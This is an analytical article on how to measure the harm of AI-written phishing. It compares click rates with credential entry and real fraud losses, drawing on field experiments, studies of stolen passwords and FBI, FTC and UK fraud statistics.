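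Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates directly with later ones, because it had replaced a single ChatGPT prompt with a more elaborate AI agent. The comparison between November 2024 and March 2025 is more informative, since the AI rate rose by about a third in a few months. The agent sent 70,000 emails in each of those rounds, so random error is small. But the agent was sometimes asked to improve an attack that a person had written, so the AI results include human work. Hoxhunt does not say whether it assigned users to AI and human emails at random.

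In absolute terms, AI's lead in March 2025 was 0.53 percentage points, or 53 additional clicks per 10,000 emails. Hoxhunt calls this AI's "Skynet Moment" for social engineering and, on the same page, advertises the agent as part of its training product. The company has a commercial interest in finding that AI phishing is dangerous and that its training protects against it. That is a good reason to want an independent replication with a published protocol, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

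### What a click can mean

Researchers usually count a click as a successful deception, but some people click out of curiosity, and others suspect a trick and want to see where the link goes. The Braunschweig university seems to have anticipated this, because it told staff not to click even if they thought an email was part of the exercise.

Czybik and colleagues asked people who clicked why they did, but only 19 of 498 completed the questionnaire. Among recipients of AI-personalised emails who answered the relevant questions, curiosity was the strongest of the motives listed. On average, they also leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. These answers are weak evidence because so few people replied, and because they already knew the email was fake, so some may have claimed to be suspicious to avoid looking gullible. But if the answers are even partly accurate,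 some of the 330 clicks came from people who would have been wary of the next page.

Many organisations use security software that opens links in incoming emails to check for malicious pages, and a researcher's server may record these visits as clicks. Suppose 2% of recipients click on one email and 6% on another, and a scanner opens the links in 5% of the copies of each. The server then records click rates of 6.9% and 10.7%. The difference is almost unchanged, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.55. If the scanner checks one kind of email more often, it can also create a difference where none exists.

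Researchers can check their data for clicks made by email scanners. In the test on older adults, the 73 emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek received no clicks. If scanners had been opening 5% of links, the chance of recording no clicks on those emails would have been about 2%, so scanners probably added few clicks to the results. Researchers can also include a link that human readers can't see, since any visit to it must come from software.

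A person who is deceived into clicking may still be protected afterward. A password manager normally fills in a password only at the web address where the user saved it, so it offers nothing on a lookalike page. The user can still type the password by hand, but the missing suggestion is a warning. Browsers also block many known phishing pages. Click experiments don't test these protections, because the link leads to an explanation instead of a fake login page. But some real attacks exploit a browser flaw and need only a click.

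People can click on a scam without losing money. One of the older volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on a simulated offer of discounts and later told Reuters that he didn't need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked. He had previously given his credit card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. An experiment that counted clicks or submitted card details would have recorded the real scam as a success, even though he lost nothing.

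The conversion rate after the click may also differ between emails. In Braunschweig, AI-personalised emails had 2.1 times the click rate of the human-written password reset. In real attacks on passwords, the personalised emails would have collected more passwords per email delivered only if the people who clicked on them were at least 48% as likely to enter one as those who clicked on the reset. The figure could plausibly be lower, because someone who opens a password-reset link expects to enter a password, unlike someone who opens a conference invitation.

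## Field experiments that also record entered credentials

*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, calls the Braunschweig experiment the largest field study of its kind. An earlier experiment had more recipients, 9,129, and recorded both who clicked and who then typed something into the page. Because both outcomes come from the same people, we can test how well clicks stand in for credential entry, much as medical researchers test a surrogate endpoint.

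### Three lures and two writers

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's organisation, as they would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account. Employees of a large public university, including student workers, each received one email.

The experiment used three lures: a supervisor asking for information about professional development, a university office inviting staff to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and an unfamiliar colleague offering a remote job. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote a version of every lure from the same prompt. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model from March 2023, several generations behind current ones. The eclipse suggests that the experiment took place in late 2023 or early 2024.

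The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. This kept the lure constant between the two writers, unlike in the Braunschweig experiment. But it may also have made the human emails more like the AI ones, hiding part of any difference between them.

| Lure | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data | Entered, of clicked |
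|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 955 (62.0%) | 334 (21.7%) | 164 (10.6%) | 49% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 919 (61.7%) | 318 (21.3%) | 165 (11.1%) | 52% |
| Eclipse | Human | 1,591 | 574 (36.1%) | 106 (6.7%) | 40 (2.5%) | 38% |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 597 (40.4%) | 153 (10.3%) | 62 (4.2%) | 41% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 831 (54.7%) | 68 (4.5%) | 18 (1.2%) | 26% |
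| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 715 (47.4%) | 73 (4.8%) | 14 (0.9%) | 19% |

The emails bypassed the university's filters, so the rates are calculated over all recipients. The security team did not save what people typed, so the count may include wrong or invented passwords. The paper mostly describes the outcome as login credentials but once as "data or credentials", so some entries may have been less sensitive than a password.

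Bethany and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's emails were as effective as the professional's and sometimes more so. Over all three lures, 12.2% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 5.4% entered data, compared with 10.9% and 4.8% for the professional's. They mark the difference in clicks as statistically significant, but the test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided P value of about 0.07. The P value for the difference in data entry is about 0.18.

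### More clicks, more entries

Across the six emails, click rates and entry rates have a correlation of 0.998. Ranking the three lures by clicks gives the same order as ranking them by entries. Some of this correlation arises because people can't enter data without clicking first.

Clicks were a worse guide to how much the lures differed. The supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer, but 10 times as many entries. About 50% of the people who clicked on the supervisor's request went on to enter data, compared with 39% for the eclipse and 23% for the job offer. Applying the conversion rate from the supervisor's request to clicks on the job offer would have predicted more than twice as many entries as there were.

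The recipient's job seems to have mattered less than the lure. In each of the three largest job groups, 40% to 48% of those who clicked went on to enter data.

The results probably differ between lures because some attract more people who are only curious. Someone who opens a link from a supervisor has been told to fill something in, but someone who opens an unexpected job offer may just want to see what it is. The researchers invited all 463 people who had entered data to complete a questionnaire, and 34 did. On average, they agreed strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email (4.8 out of 5). In Braunschweig, people who had only clicked gave curiosity as their strongest motive. Both questionnaires had very low response rates, but the answers fit the idea that entering data distinguishes people who were deceived from people who were only curious.

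### The effect of AI on each outcome

To study AI misuse, we need to know whether AI's effect on clicks predicts its effect on entries. Subtracting the professional's rate from GPT-4's gives three pairs of effects, in percentage points. (The 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.)

| Lure | Effect on opens | Effect on clicks | Effect on entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | −0.3 (−3.8 to 3.2) | −0.3 (−3.3 to 2.6) | +0.4 (−1.8 to 2.6) |
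| Eclipse | +4.3 (0.8 to 7.7) | +3.7 (1.7 to 5.7) | +1.7 (0.4 to 3.0) |
| Job offer | −7.3 (−10.8 to −3.7) | +0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.5) |

The eclipse is the only lure where the effects on clicks and entries have the same sign, and the only one where either effect is clearly different from zero. GPT-4 got slightly fewer clicks and slightly more entries for the supervisor's request, and the reverse for the job offer.

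This is only weak evidence against clicks. If AI made no difference, the estimated effects on clicks and entries would still have opposite signs by chance about 27% of the time for the supervisor email and 35% for the job-offer email. The signs would match more than half the time only because both outcomes come from the same people, so their errors are correlated, as they were in the A/B tests.

Counting how often the effects on two metrics share a sign tells us little here. Opens are further from harm than clicks, yet the effect on opens has the same sign as the effect on entered credentials for two of the three lures. A researcher who measured only opens would also have concluded that GPT-4 was clearly worse than the professional at writing job offers, although its version got as many clicks.

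The Prentice criterion holds if, once we know who clicked, the writer makes no further difference to who enters credentials. It holds automatically among people who did not click. Among those who did, the conversion rate was 3 points higher for GPT-4 with the supervisor and eclipse lures and 7 points lower with the job offer. Across all three lures combined, it was 1 point higher for GPT-4, with a 95% interval from −5 to 7. The data are therefore compatible with the criterion, though a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

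For the eclipse email, most of AI's advantage came from getting more people to click. GPT-4's version had 1.55 times the click rate of the professional's and 1.07 times the conversion rate, which multiply to 1.67 times the entry rate. Measuring only clicks would have slightly understated the relative increase in entries, at 55% instead of 67%.

Counting clicks would also have required fewer recipients. To have an 80% chance of detecting effects as large as those for the eclipse email, researchers would need about 900 recipients per group if they counted clicks and 1,800 if they counted entered credentials.

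### How many experiments would settle it

Three pairs of effects are too few to establish or refute a trial-level association. The R² between the effects on clicks and on entries is 0.75, but three unrelated pairs would produce an R² at least that high a third of the time.

The prediction interval from the earlier section on medicine leads to the same conclusion. If a new AI tool raised clicks by 5 percentage points, the line through the three pairs would predict an increase of 2.1 points in entries, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +17. Because the interval widens faster than the line rises, there is no surrogate threshold effect, meaning that no effect on clicks would be large enough for us to predict a non-zero effect on entries with 95% confidence from these three pairs.

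A rough calculation shows how many experiments it would take. If ρ is the true correlation between the two effects and ρ₀ is the value we want to rule out, the number of experiments needed for an 80% chance of success is about

n ≈ 3 + (2.80 / (z(ρ) − z(ρ₀)))², where z(ρ) = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

If the true R² is 0.6 (ρ = 0.77) and effects are measured perfectly, we would need 11 experiments to show that there is some association (ρ₀ = 0). We would need 27 to show that the correlation exceeds 0.85, the German agency's standard for a high correlation, even if its true value were 0.95.

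Measurement error increases the number of experiments needed. Suppose the true effects of AI vary between lures with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for clicks and 1 for entries, which is a guess based on very little data. With about 1,500 recipients per group, as in the university experiment, the reliabilities would be about 0.76 for clicks and 0.62 for entries. A true R² of 0.6 would then appear as 0.28, and showing that any association exists would take about 26 experiments instead of 11. Meeting the stricter standard would take considerably more.

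Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the formula ignores the correlated errors. Researchers could avoid the correlation by splitting the recipients at random and estimating the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on entries from the other, but each estimate would then be based on half as many people.

Twenty-six experiments of this size would require about 78,000 emails. A large employer could send that many and could run the experiments together, since one campaign can include many lures. Writing 26 pairs of emails that are different enough to count as separate tests would be harder.

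### When the effect comes after the click

At least one company has already sent more emails than that in a single experiment, though none of them involved AI. In the study described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months in 2019 and 2020. Five of the emails linked to a false website, and three carried an attachment that asked the reader to enable macros, small programs that can install malware. The researchers call entering a password or enabling macros a "dangerous action".

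Of the 117,864 emails, 6,680 (5.7%) led to a click and 4,885 (4.1%) to a dangerous action, a conversion rate of 73%. That rate is too high for passwords because it includes three email templates with attachments. The company couldn't see who had opened an attachment without enabling macros, so the researchers counted each dangerous action as one click for those templates. If attachments accounted for three eighths of the dangerous actions, for example, the conversion rate for the other five templates would be 63%.

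The paper compares groups of employees but does not break clicks down by lure. The company randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short warning above each simulated email, a third to see a detailed warning and a third to see none. It also randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page whenever they performed a dangerous action.

| Group | Clicks | Dangerous actions | Conversion rate |
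|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3,964 | 2,994 | 76% |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 | 70% |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 | 69% |
| No training page | 3,087 | 2,155 | 70% |
| Training page | 3,593 | 2,730 | 76% |

Clicks were a good guide to the warnings' effect on dangerous actions. The short warning reduced clicks by 64% and dangerous actions by 67%, and the detailed warning reduced them by 67% and 70%, respectively.

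The training page unexpectedly made employees' behavior worse, and clicks alone understate how much worse. Employees in the training group clicked 16% more often (506 more clicks) and performed 27% more dangerous actions (575 more). Even if every additional click had led to a dangerous action, 69 of the additional dangerous actions would be unexplained, so the groups must also have differed in what employees did after clicking.

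Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it made them feel safe. Someone who believes the company will catch real attacks has less reason to stop at a login page.

*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports two experiments with about 7,000 employees of a German hospital. In the experiment on protections, employees in one group who clicked the link saw a browser warning before they could reach the false login page. Per email sent, that group was 44% less likely to log in than the control group. A study that counted only clicks would have missed this benefit, because the warning appeared after the click.

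Across the groups in that experiment, between 46% and 88% of those who clicked tried to log in. As in the other experiments, nobody checked whether the passwords were genuine. A click count also would not capture any effect an AI system could have after the click, for instance by producing a more convincing login page.

### Why conversion rates differ so much

In the hospital's other experiment, the conversion rate varied little. Tolsdorf and colleagues compared 12 emails about either an email account or the payroll system. The emails differed in features such as urgency, formatting and when they were sent. Click rates ranged from 21% to 44%, while the share of clickers who tried to log in ranged only from 79% to 91%.

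That is about twice the 44% in the university experiment. The emails probably explain much of the gap, since people who click on a message about their account or their pay expect to log in. The hospital's fake login page was also a close copy of the real one.

An experiment at three companies in Central Europe in spring 2024 shows a similar pattern. Some employees received an email telling them to reactivate a blocked account, with either a button or a QR code. Others received an invitation to a staff survey. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already outdated at the time, wrote the invitation from public information about the company. The smallest company received only 60 emails, so it is not in the table.

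| Company | Email | Sent | Visited the page | Entered credentials | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Account, button | 567 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Finance | Account, QR code | 558 | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Finance | AI-written survey | 589 | 125 | 59 | 47% |
| Manufacturing | Account, button | 17,751 | 936 | 531 | 57% |
| Manufacturing | AI-written survey | 17,753 | 499 | 243 | 49% |

At both companies, people who clicked the button in the account email were more likely to enter their credentials than people who clicked the survey invitation. At the finance company, the QR code got more visits than the button but fewer credentials. The numbers are tiny, but a plausible reason is that people scan the code with a phone and may keep their passwords only on their work computer.

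At the finance company, the AI-written survey email had 10 times as many visits per email as the account-button email and 6.3 times as many entries. At the manufacturer, it had about half as many of each. Visit counts therefore correctly showed which email collected more entries at both companies, but they overstated the survey's advantage at the finance company by more than half. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the two emails used different lures.

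These conversion rates give mixed evidence on whether the AI-personalised emails in Braunschweig would have collected more passwords than the password reset, which the experiment left open. To do so, they needed at least 48% of the password reset's conversion rate. The survey's conversion rate was 63% of the account email's at the finance company and 86% at the manufacturer, and with either ratio the AI emails would have collected more passwords. But in the university experiment, the job offer's conversion rate was only 45% of that for the supervisor's request, and with that ratio they would not have.

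### What the choice of lure does to an AI effect

The lure also has a large influence on whether people click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed simulated phishing emails that a Californian healthcare organisation sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. The study tested training, and employees "failed" by clicking the link, so the results do not show how many would have entered a password.

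Failure rates for the ten lures ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Even two emails about staff benefits had very different rates, 7.6% for open enrolment and 30.8% for vacation policy.

Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The gap between the strongest and weakest lures was 17 times as large. Ho and colleagues could detect such a small effect because they randomly assigned people to training or a control group, sent both groups the same lures and had data from many emails per person.

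If a study had AI write an email with one of these lures and a person write an email with another, it could report a large effect of AI even if it made no difference who wrote the emails. The failure rates of two randomly chosen lures from the ten differ by an average of 11 points. In 33 of the 45 possible pairs, the difference is larger than the 3.7 points that separated GPT-4 from the professional on the eclipse email.

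Giving both writers the same lure removes this problem, but the result may still apply only to that lure. In the training data, the apparent effect of training varied by email. For an email about a login account, 3.4% of the control group failed, compared with an average of 1.1% across the four training groups, which suggests that training prevents two thirds of clicks. The figures were 1.6% and 1.9% for the Outlook password email, and 31.0% and 30.7% for the vacation policy email. The estimates for the weakest lures are noisy, but a study with only one email could have reported anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

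The strength of the lure also affects how large an AI effect looks and how easily a study can detect it. If AI raised the click rate of every email by a fifth, the increase would be 0.4 percentage points for the Outlook password email and 6.2 for the vacation policy email. Researchers would need about 23,000 recipients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, but only about 900 for the second. They therefore have good reason to choose strong lures, and a null result with a weak lure is very little evidence that AI has no effect.

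The conclusion of the university experiment depends on the lure. Bethany and colleagues would have reported a 55% increase in clicks from GPT-4 if they had sent only the eclipse email, and no difference if they had sent only the supervisor's request.

If we treat the three lures as a sample of those a criminal might use, the average effect on clicks is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 6.6. Pooling all recipients gives a much narrower interval, from −0.1 to 2.5, but it applies only to these emails. Sending the same six emails to even an unlimited number of recipients would reduce the margin of error for the average lure only from about 5.3 points to 4.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tried only three lures.

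## What records of real attacks show between the click and the loss

Simulated phishing ends, at the latest, when someone types a password into a fake page, so only records of real attacks can show what criminals do next. Banks, email providers and police hold most of these records, and each sees a different part of the attack.

### From a fake page to a fraudulent transaction

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed customers of a large financial company from phishing pages to fraud on their accounts. They could do this because many phishing pages load images and scripts from the servers of the company they imitate, and some send victims on to its real website afterwards. In both cases the victim's browser contacts the company, which can see the address of the fake page. If the browser holds a cookie from an earlier visit to the real site, the company can identify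 the customer.

The researchers applied this method to a year of traffic, from October 2018 to September 2019. After removing false matches, they had 19.4 million web requests involving 404,628 phishing addresses. They matched 25% of the requests to customer accounts and attributed 19% to automated crawlers. They could not identify the visitors behind the other 56%. The method covered about 39% of the hostnames known to host phishing against the company, and it misses phishers who avoid contact with the company's servers.

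The company then found that 7.42% of the identified customers later had a fraudulent transaction. The fraud took place about five days after the visit on average, though the fastest criminals needed less than an hour.

### What the 7.42% counts

Bethany and colleagues cite this figure as the share of visitors who surrendered their credentials and then experienced fraud, and the abstract of *Sunrise to Sunset* uses similar words. But the researchers inferred from the order of events that these visitors had entered a password, and did not observe it directly. The figure also covers only visitors who were customers of one company and whose browsers still held the company's cookie. The fraud rate would be far lower among everyone who received the email, and probably higher among people who entered a password.

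The 7.4% rate also doesn't measure how much fraud the phishing pages caused, because there is no comparison group. Some customers would have suffered fraud anyway, for instance because criminals had their password from a data breach. If 1% of customers would have (an invented figure), the pages would account for 6.4 of the 7.4 percentage points. The timing suggests that the visits caused most of the fraud, since 96% of the fraudulent transactions came within two weeks of the visit.

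Two facts suggest that the 7.42% figure is low. The company could not see fraud committed elsewhere with the same stolen details, and Oest and colleagues told the company about tens of thousands of visits so that it could protect the accounts. They regard the figure as a lower bound for a weaker reason, which is that some of the unidentified visitors must also have been victims. Including those visitors would increase the base as well as the number of victims, so the percentage might not rise.

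The abstract also mentions 4.8 million "victims who visited phishing pages", but that figure is the number of web requests from identified customers. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so there were probably about 2 million visits, and some people may have made more than one. The company did not allow the researchers to publish how much money the criminals took.

### Why two clicks can carry different risks

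The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the traffic from identified customers. A tool that raised poor phishing campaigns to average would therefore add few victims, while one that helped more criminals run campaigns like the largest could add many. An experiment that compares average click rates can't distinguish these two tools.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. When the researchers grouped attacks by domain, the average rose to 13.55 days, because criminals often replace a blocked address with another on the same domain. One such campaign lasted 259 days.

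The danger of a click also depends on when it happens. Security companies detected the average attack nearly nine hours after the first victim arrived, by which time 63% of the victims had already visited. Browsers then began to show warnings. Within an hour of detection, the pages were 72% as effective as before, falling to 44% after two hours and less than 10% after seven. If AI helped criminals replace blocked pages faster, losses per click could rise without any change in the click rate.

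Theft also seems more likely when people go further into the fake site. Victims who loaded more pages than average and then returned to the company's real site were about ten times as likely as others to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal. Oest and colleagues think these people had filled in several forms. This is an association among individual victims, so it doesn't show that an AI tool that kept people on the page longer would increase theft by a similar factor.

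### From a stolen password to a stolen account

Google has published two studies of what happens to stolen passwords. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) examined accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017) collected stolen passwords from the criminal market and checked which of them opened Google accounts.

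Their main conversion rates have very different bases:

| Event | Rate | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone submits the form | 13.7% | Views of 100 phishing forms | Bursztein and colleagues |
| A criminal tries the password within 30 minutes | 20% | 200 decoy accounts | Bursztein and colleagues |
| A criminal tries the password within 7 hours | 50% | 200 decoy accounts | Bursztein and colleagues |
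| The criminal has the right password | 75% | Accounts that criminals tried to enter | Bursztein and colleagues |
| The password opens the victim's Google account | 24.8% | Phishing victims with a Google account | Thomas and colleagues |

The submission rate ranged from 3% to 45% between forms, with the lowest rates on crude pages that had only username and password boxes. The average of 13.7% is lower than the conversion rates in the simulations, but it is a share of page views, so a person who loaded the page twice and submitted it once would count as 50%. We can't divide the financial company's 7.42% by 13.7% to find how often a submitted password leads to fraud, because the two figures come from different companies and years, and the 7.42% is a share of customers rather than page views.

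Google's researchers typed the login details of 200 decoy accounts into 200 phishing pages to measure how fast criminals act. Criminals never tried to log in to some of the accounts, perhaps because someone had shut down the page or the mailbox that collected the passwords.

The rates of 75% and 24.8% are compatible because they measure different things. The 75% rate covers attempts to log in to Google, where criminals presumably tried passwords they thought would work. The 24.8% rate covers passwords stolen by phishing pages of all kinds, including imitations of Dropbox and other services. Many victims had typed a password they did not use for Google, and some had typed nonsense, since 5% of the Gmail addresses entered on phishing pages did not exist. Most of these entries are useless to a criminal who wants the email account, but the field experiments would have counted them.

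Even a working password may not lead to a loss. Bursztein and colleagues found that criminals spent an average of three minutes searching an account, mainly for financial terms such as "wire transfer". They left if the account did not look valuable, and otherwise spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it.

One entered password can lead to several losses or to none, and the person who loses money may never have clicked. Criminals who hijacked an account often wrote to the owner's contacts, claiming that the owner had been robbed abroad and needed a loan. In a sample of 200 malicious messages from hijacked accounts, 65% were scams of this kind and 35% were further phishing. Over the following 60 days, the contacts of hijacked users were themselves hijacked 36 times as often as random users.

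### How much phishing raises the odds of takeover

Thomas and colleagues compared people whose valid Google password had been exposed with random Google users. The odds of a hijacking were 463 times as high for phishing victims, 39 times for victims of keyloggers (programs that record what people type), and 12 times for victims of data breaches.

The researchers published odds ratios because Google misses an unknown number of hijackings, which makes percentages unreliable. The same odds ratio can correspond to very different risks, depending on how common hijacking is. An odds ratio of 463 would imply a 4.4% risk for phishing victims if one in 10,000 random accounts were hijacked in a year, and a 32% risk if one in 1,000 were. The earlier Google study found about 9 manual hijackings per million active users per day, or roughly 0.3% a year, which would imply a risk of about 60%. That figure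 is only a rough guide because the calculation mixes different years and ways of counting.

Among people whose valid password was exposed, the odds of account takeover were 40 times as high for phishing victims as for data breach victims. This is partly because Google may block a login from an unfamiliar place or device, or ask for further proof of identity, even if the password is correct. Phishing pages can collect the information needed to imitate the victim, and 83% of the phishing kits (ready-made packages for building such pages) recorded the victim's location. Passwords from old breaches usually came without such details. A study that counted only valid passwords would miss this difference in risk.

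### Second login steps and stolen sessions

The old Google figures probably overstate how useful a stolen password alone is today, because many services now use multi-factor login, which requires a second step such as a code sent to a phone. In 2017, only about 3% of users who had recovered a hijacked account then turned on a second step.

Criminals can get past some of these protections. Two of the large attacks that Oest and colleagues inspected in 2019 used pages that relayed everything the victim typed to the real site in real time. Such a page can capture a one-time code while it is still valid. Criminals can also steal a session. After a login, a website gives the browser a token so that the user does not have to log in again on every page, and anyone who copies that token can use the account without the password or the code. Physical security keys offer much better protection against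 relay pages because they respond only to the genuine web address.

The effect on the funnel is easy to work out. Let m be the share of accounts with a second step, and q the share of attacks on those accounts that get past it. The share of working passwords that still lead to a takeover is then

1 − m(1 − q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of accounts have a second login step and 20% of attacks on those accounts get past it. Then 52% of working passwords lead to a takeover. If an AI tool helped criminals get past the second step 80% of the time, that share would rise to 88%, which is 69% more takeovers from the same number of passwords. Neither clicks nor credential entries would show the increase. Conversely, if more people used security keys, losses could fall while AI was raising click rates.

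Criminals can get around login protections by calling the victim and asking for the login code. In 2025 the FBI warned about criminals who take over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff. It counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover that year, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $77,000 per complaint. One incident can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

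### Seven accounts at a university

Shortly before Bethany and colleagues ran their experiment, criminals attacked the host university from inside its own email system. They compromised seven accounts, used mailbox rules to hide their activity and tried to divert payments to an overseas account. The university put the cost at $73,500, or $10,500 per account.

The $73,500 was probably almost all staff time and does not appear to include any stolen money. The response took more than 2,000 staff hours, which works out to at most $37 an hour. The university also estimated that staff time for the 4,192 phishing incidents it recorded over two years cost $4.8 million, or about $1,150 per incident. Each investigation typically took more than 30 hours, so the hourly rate was similar.

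So an attack can be expensive even if the criminals steal nothing, and a measure of stolen money would miss this cost. But the seven accounts are a poor basis for estimating the cost of a stolen password. In the simulated attack at the same university, 463 people entered data. At $10,500 each, the cost would be $4.9 million, slightly more than the total staff cost of all real phishing incidents in two years. The attack on the seven accounts cost 64 times as much as an average incident, and it probably appears in the paper because it was so serious.

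### From contact to loss in fraud reports

To measure how many people reach each stage of a scam, we would ask a random sample whether they had received a scam message, whether they responded and whether they lost money. Complaint data cover some of these stages, but only for people who chose to report.

Among people who reported fraud to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the share who lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. Total losses rose by 25%, to $12.5 billion, while the number of reports stayed about the same, so counting only reports would have shown almost no change in harm. With exactly the same number of reports, the higher share alone would have raised losses by 41%, so the average loss per person who lost money must have fallen by about 11%.

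For imposter scams, in which criminals pretend to be a bank, company or government agency, the share was lower. Quartz (2026) gives the FTC's figures for 2025 as about 1 million reports, with roughly four in five people losing nothing. That is a conversion rate of 20% from report to loss, but the rate from contact to loss must be much lower, because people who lose money have more reason to report. The relationship is

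true odds of loss = observed odds ÷ reporting ratio

where the reporting ratio is how much more likely people are to report if they lost money. A share of 20% means odds of 0.25. If victims with losses were ten times as likely to report as people who lost nothing, the true odds would be 0.025 and the conversion rate 2.4%. If they were 100 times as likely, it would be 0.25%.

The rise from 27% to 38% in the share of fraud reports to the FTC that involved a loss could mean that scams succeeded more often, or that fewer people who lost nothing reported them. The FTC's figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, although the increase in total losses favours the first.

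Some victims don't report because they don't know they are victims. In 2025 an FBI programme contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of it. Surveys would miss these people too. If AI makes scams more convincing, victims might take longer to notice, and complaints could fall for a while even as losses rise.

Estimates of unreported losses involve a lot of guesswork. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. Its estimates for crimes involving cryptocurrency ($80.7 billion) and fraud using AI ($6.3 billion) are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to every category. That would be correct only if victims reported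 every kind of loss equally often, and a company that loses $1 million is surely more likely to contact the FBI than a person who loses $50.

British data depend less on complaints to the authorities, because they come from banks and card companies. Payment Expert (2026) reports 4.06 million confirmed fraud cases in 2025 and describes this as eight people defrauded every minute. But UK Finance (2026), the banking association that publishes the data, counts each card or account as a separate case, so a person with three stolen cards counts three times.

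### Most of the money goes in a few kinds of fraud

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. A few kinds of fraud account for most of the money:

| Crime type | Share of complaints | Share of losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 19.0% | 1.0% | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 8.8% | 0.6% | $1,400 |
| Investment fraud | 7.2% | 41.4% | $118,500 |
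| Technical support fraud | 4.7% | 10.2% | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 2.5% | 14.6% | $123,000 |

Investment fraud and business email compromise together made up about 10% of complaints and 56% of losses. Some frauds that began with phishing are recorded under other complaint types, but even doubling the losses recorded as phishing would add only about as much as a 7% increase in losses from business email compromise.

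Many of the most costly frauds need no link. In one case from August 2025, home buyers received an email that seemed to come from their attorneys and wired more than $449,000 to a criminal's account. The email didn't send them to a fake page or try to steal a password, so its click rate would have been zero. The FBI had the receiving bank freeze the account while the full amount was still there. Investment fraud usually starts with a text message, an advertisement or a contact on social media or a dating app, and continues as a conversation. Even among 100 phishing emails that Google's researchers examined in 2014, 38 contained no link and asked people to reply with their login details.

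Counts and losses can also move in opposite directions over time:

| Year | Phishing complaints to the FBI | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

Complaints fell by 36% over two years while losses rose more than elevenfold. A few very large losses, or a change in how analysts classify complaints, could explain much of the rise.

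The UK shows a similar pattern. In authorised push payment fraud, criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. In *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, Tennant (2026) reports 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 per case. These made up about 6% of fraud cases but 45% of losses. Unauthorised fraud, which is mostly card fraud, cost £703.4 million, or about £185 per case. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% even though the number of cases rose.

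Banks stop much of the attempted theft and repay some of the rest. Payment Expert reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, "equivalent to 70p in every £1" attempted, but the share falls to 57p if we include push payments. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that banks reimbursed 61% of push payment victims, but the amount it gives, £354.3 million, is 61% of the money lost, which may not match the share of victims repaid. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) notes that the regulator's rules have made reimbursement mandatory since October 2024. This shifts the loss from victims to banks without reducing the amount stolen, so a study has to state whose losses it means.

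### Why a median or a count misleads

In the FTC's 2025 data, the median loss among people who lost money to imposter scams was $700. The average was at least $9,500, because about 200,000 people lost money, and losses to fake businesses and fake government agencies alone came to about $1.9 billion. Multiplying the number of victims by the median loss gives only $140 million, which is too low by a factor of at least 13.

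The difference comes from a small number of very large losses, some above $1 million. If the losses followed a lognormal distribution, a common rough model for skewed amounts of money, the top 1% of victims, or 2,000 people, would account for about half of the total. A criminal tool that doubled those victims' losses would raise total losses by about half and leave the median unchanged.

Large losses also seem to be driving the trend. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who linked the latest rise to "a sharp increase" in reports of losses of $100,000 or more. The median reasonably describes what a typical victim loses, but it is the wrong figure for estimating total harm.

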